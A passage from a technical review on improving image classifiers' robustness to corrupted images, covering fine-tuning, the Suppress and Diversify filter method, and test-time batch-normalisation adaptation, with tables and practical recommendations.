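LAION-C is also less relevant to a camera user than ImageNet-C, because no lens produces geometric shapes. Someone who expects fog still needs to test on fog, whether or not the model has trained on foggy pictures. LAION-C is more useful for judging how a model might cope with a problem that nobody anticipated. Even so, across 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the two tests put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order (a rank correlation of 0.66, measured by Kendall's tau).

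### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues to train the pretrained network, usually on a smaller set of labelled images, and often raises clean accuracy. It raised the clean ImageNet accuracy of DINOv2's largest model from 86.5% to 88.5% at 224 pixels, and from 86.7% to 88.9% at 448. *DINOv2* gives corruption scores only for the frozen models, so this experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the model less robust.

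Fine-tuning on clean photographs could plausibly erode robustness, because it does nothing to preserve features that are useful only on corrupted ones. The Proteus student networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and still became robust, apparently because they were imitating a robust network. This suggests that fine-tuning could limit the erosion by penalising the network for moving too far from the original model's outputs. That idea is inferred from the student experiments and has not been tested as a defence against corruption.

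Training on the expected corruption works, even for a large model. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their ViT-H on the LAION-C distortions, its accuracy on them rose by 30 points and its accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.6 points (from 99.8% to 99.2% on the 16 categories). They warn against using this to improve a benchmark score, but it is the right approach for a factory camera with a known blur problem.

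The benefit may not extend to other corruptions, as Gao and colleagues found when they fine-tuned a vision transformer on blur or noise.

The evidence for general-purpose defences during fine-tuning comes mainly from ResNets. Rusak and colleagues' fine-tuning with noise raised accuracy on corrupted images by 10 points, and fine-tuning with AugMix images lowered the mCE by 7 points in the PixMix experiments. Both started from a ResNet-50 with standard training, which had much more room to improve than a large DINOv2 model.

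Small-radius adversarial training is the least promising of the three, because Kireev and colleagues found a gain of less than a point on ImageNet-100-C. They trained their models from scratch, so a web-pretrained model might respond differently.

Four short runs would settle the question for a particular model and task:

1. Freeze the model and train only a linear classifier.
2. Fine-tune the whole model with ordinary cropping and flipping.
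3. Fine-tune it with AugMix and the consistency loss.
4. Fine-tune it with Gaussian noise on half the images.

If the second run has lower corruption accuracy than the first, fine-tuning has reduced robustness, and the other two runs show how much of the drop augmentation prevents. The comparison should also include the clean accuracy of all four runs.

### Changing the network's training instead of the images

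*Suppress and Diversify* (S&D) leaves the training images alone and modifies the filters in the network's first stage. It starts from the observation that some filters react much more strongly to corruption than others. For a filter $P$, an image $x$ and its corrupted version $h(x)$, the sensitivity is

$$D = \frac{\|P(x) - P(h(x))\|}{\|x - h(x)\|}$$

A small $D$ means that the filter's output changes little compared with the change in the image. Such stable features became scarcer in the deeper layers of a ResNet-18. The researchers then switched off either the more stable or the less stable half of the first-stage filters and retrained only a linear classifier on clean images. Corruption reduced accuracy less when the more stable half remained.

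S&D makes use of this early in training:

1. **Score the filters.** After each of the first few epochs, the program compares the filters' outputs on clean and corrupted images. It adds a bonus that grows with time, because later filters are better at distinguishing categories, and keeps the best-scoring set.
2. **Suppress.** It discards the less stable half of that set.
3. **Diversify.** It fills the gaps with altered copies of the remaining filters, made by shuffling their channels and then flipping or transposing them.
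4. **Continue training.** It puts the new set into the network and freezes it while the other layers train as usual.

The table gives clean accuracy in per cent and mCE before and after adding S&D. C-bar tests corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE | C-bar mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.7 → 74.5 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
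| ResNet-50, AugMix | 76.2 → 74.9 | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7 → 79.5 | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 84.0 → 82.9 | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 |

In each case, S&D lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C by 3 to 5 points and clean accuracy by just over one point. On C-bar, the ResNet-50 gains mostly disappeared, and the result with AugMix was slightly worse. Only ConvNeXt improved about equally on both tests.

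The default program scores the filters on images with altered contrast and added noise, both of which are corruptions in ImageNet-C. The network doesn't train on these images, but they influence which filters it keeps. This overlap explains only part of the gain. When the filters are scored on solarised images instead, in which bright pixels are inverted, a ResNet-18 still improves from 32.9% to 33.8% on ImageNet-C. With contrast and noise, it reaches 34.9%.

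The ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C also varied with the random seed, from 34.2% to 37.6% across eight runs. All eight runs beat the single baseline, but the 3.4-point range is wider than the average gain of 2.5 points.

Freezing the first layers can't be the whole cause of S&D's gain. Freezing alone helped in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but the gain remained when S&D's filters continued to train, at each of four learning rates.

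To recover the lost clean accuracy, the paper also runs a standard network beside the S&D one and chooses between them by the strength of the first layer's output, which tends to differ between clean and corrupted images. This brought the standard ResNet-50 back to 75.6% on clean images, but it requires storing two networks. The corruption scores in the table come from the S&D network alone, so they don't account for cases where the method chooses the wrong network.

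S&D adds about 0.3 seconds to a 2,294-second training epoch and nothing at test time, so it is easy to add to a convolutional network trained from scratch. Transformers benefited less. On ImageNet-100-C, a tiny vision transformer's mCE fell only from 76.2 to 76.1, and another transformer, EfficientFormer, got slightly worse. The study trained all its classifiers from scratch and left larger models as an open question. S&D is poorly suited to a finished pretrained model, because the model's later layers have already adapted to the filters that S&D would replace.

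### Adapting at test time

A network can also adjust to corrupted images after training, without labels. According to Kireev and colleagues, Schneider and colleagues (2020) showed that recomputing a network's normalisation statistics improves its robustness to corruptions. PRIME's results included such a correction.

Batch normalisation rescales each signal $a$ inside the network using a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$:

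$$a' = \gamma\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2}} + \beta$$

During training, a batch normalization layer learns a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$, and stores averages of the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of its inputs for use at test time. Corruption changes the distribution of those inputs, so the stored averages no longer match it.

Suppose a signal had a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 in training, and eight foggy pictures now produce the values 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6. (A real network has one value per position in each picture, so it averages over many more numbers.) These eight values have a mean of 5 and a variance of $(1+1+0+0+0+0+1+1)/8 = 0.5$. The table shows what happens to the lowest and highest values, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

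| Statistics from | Mean | Variance | 4 becomes | 6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Foggy pictures | 5.0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| Two thirds training, one third foggy | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Batch of half clean, half foggy pictures | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

With the training statistics, every foggy picture produces a high value, as if it contained whatever the filter detects. The new statistics centre the values on zero and restore the differences between pictures. The third row uses PRIME's more conservative blend with $N = 16$, which gained 3.7 points on top of PRIME's training. Adaptation can therefore add to augmentation.

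Newer methods also update some of the network's parameters. Tent, for example, adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make predictions more confident. *Suppress and Diversify* compares several methods at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, with the corruptions presented one after another in batches of 64 images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Adaptation method | Standard training | With S&D |
|---|---|---|
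| New statistics only | 31.5 | 31.9 |
| AdaContrast | 34.9 | 38.1 |
| Tent | 37.3 | 38.3 |
| EATA | 42.1 | 42.6 |
| RMT | 42.2 | 44.2 |

A better adaptation method added up to 10.7 points, while S&D added 0.4 to 3.2. Without adaptation, S&D raised accuracy by 3.5 points over all severities. Its smaller gain with adaptation suggests that adaptation and robust training partly fix the same problem, though the two tests differ in severity.

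Recomputing statistics has three main weaknesses:

- **Small batches.** Statistics from a few pictures depend heavily on what those pictures show. If all of them show dogs, subtracting the mean removes part of what distinguishes a dog. Blending helps, because with $N = 16$ a single picture gets only 1/17 of the weight, but then the correction is also small.
- **Mixed batches.** In the last row of the worked example, half the pictures are clean. The shared mean of 3.5 suits neither half, and all the foggy values remain positive. Uploads from many users can easily produce such batches.
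- **No batch normalisation.** Vision transformers and ConvNeXt usually normalise each image separately and store no averages, so there is nothing to replace. This rules out the simplest method for most of the large pretrained models discussed here. Methods like Tent can still adjust the scale and shift, but they also risk making the model more confident in wrong answers.

### What to try first

For a small model trained from scratch, a good starting point is a modern training recipe, with AugMix or PRIME added next. If a large pretrained model is available as a teacher, training the small one to imitate it is at least as promising. The ViT-S student reached 81.8% on clean images and 50.5 on ImageNet-C. Its clean accuracy is better than that of a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix, and so is its ImageNet-C result if that score is an mCE. For a convolutional network, S&D is a further step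 that adds little overhead, if losing a point of clean accuracy is acceptable. Recomputed statistics are worth testing when similar images arrive in batches.

When a pretrained model needs fine-tuning, the first step is to compare ordinary fine-tuning with a linear classifier on the frozen model. If the likely corruption is known, about half the training images should include it. Otherwise, AugMix with its consistency loss is the better starting point because it covers a wider range of corruptions than adding noise does. Adversarial training can wait unless attacks are also a concern.

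When the pretrained model is frozen and only a linear classifier is trained on its features, the choice of model matters most, because the classifier can't restore information that the model has discarded. Models with similar clean accuracy can differ greatly in robustness to corruptions, as OpenCLIP and DINOv2 do, so it makes sense to test several on the expected corruptions. Larger input images may also help. Training the classifier on altered copies as well as clean photographs takes little compute, but it can only change how the classifier uses the existing features.

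How much augmentation helps may depend on the available computing power. At 512 pixels, the largest DINOv3 model needs about 14,500 billion operations per image, compared with 216 billion for ViT-B and 63 billion for ViT-S. A device that can run only ViT-S can't use the largest model's robustness directly, so augmentation and training the small model to imitate a larger one are still most useful on such devices.
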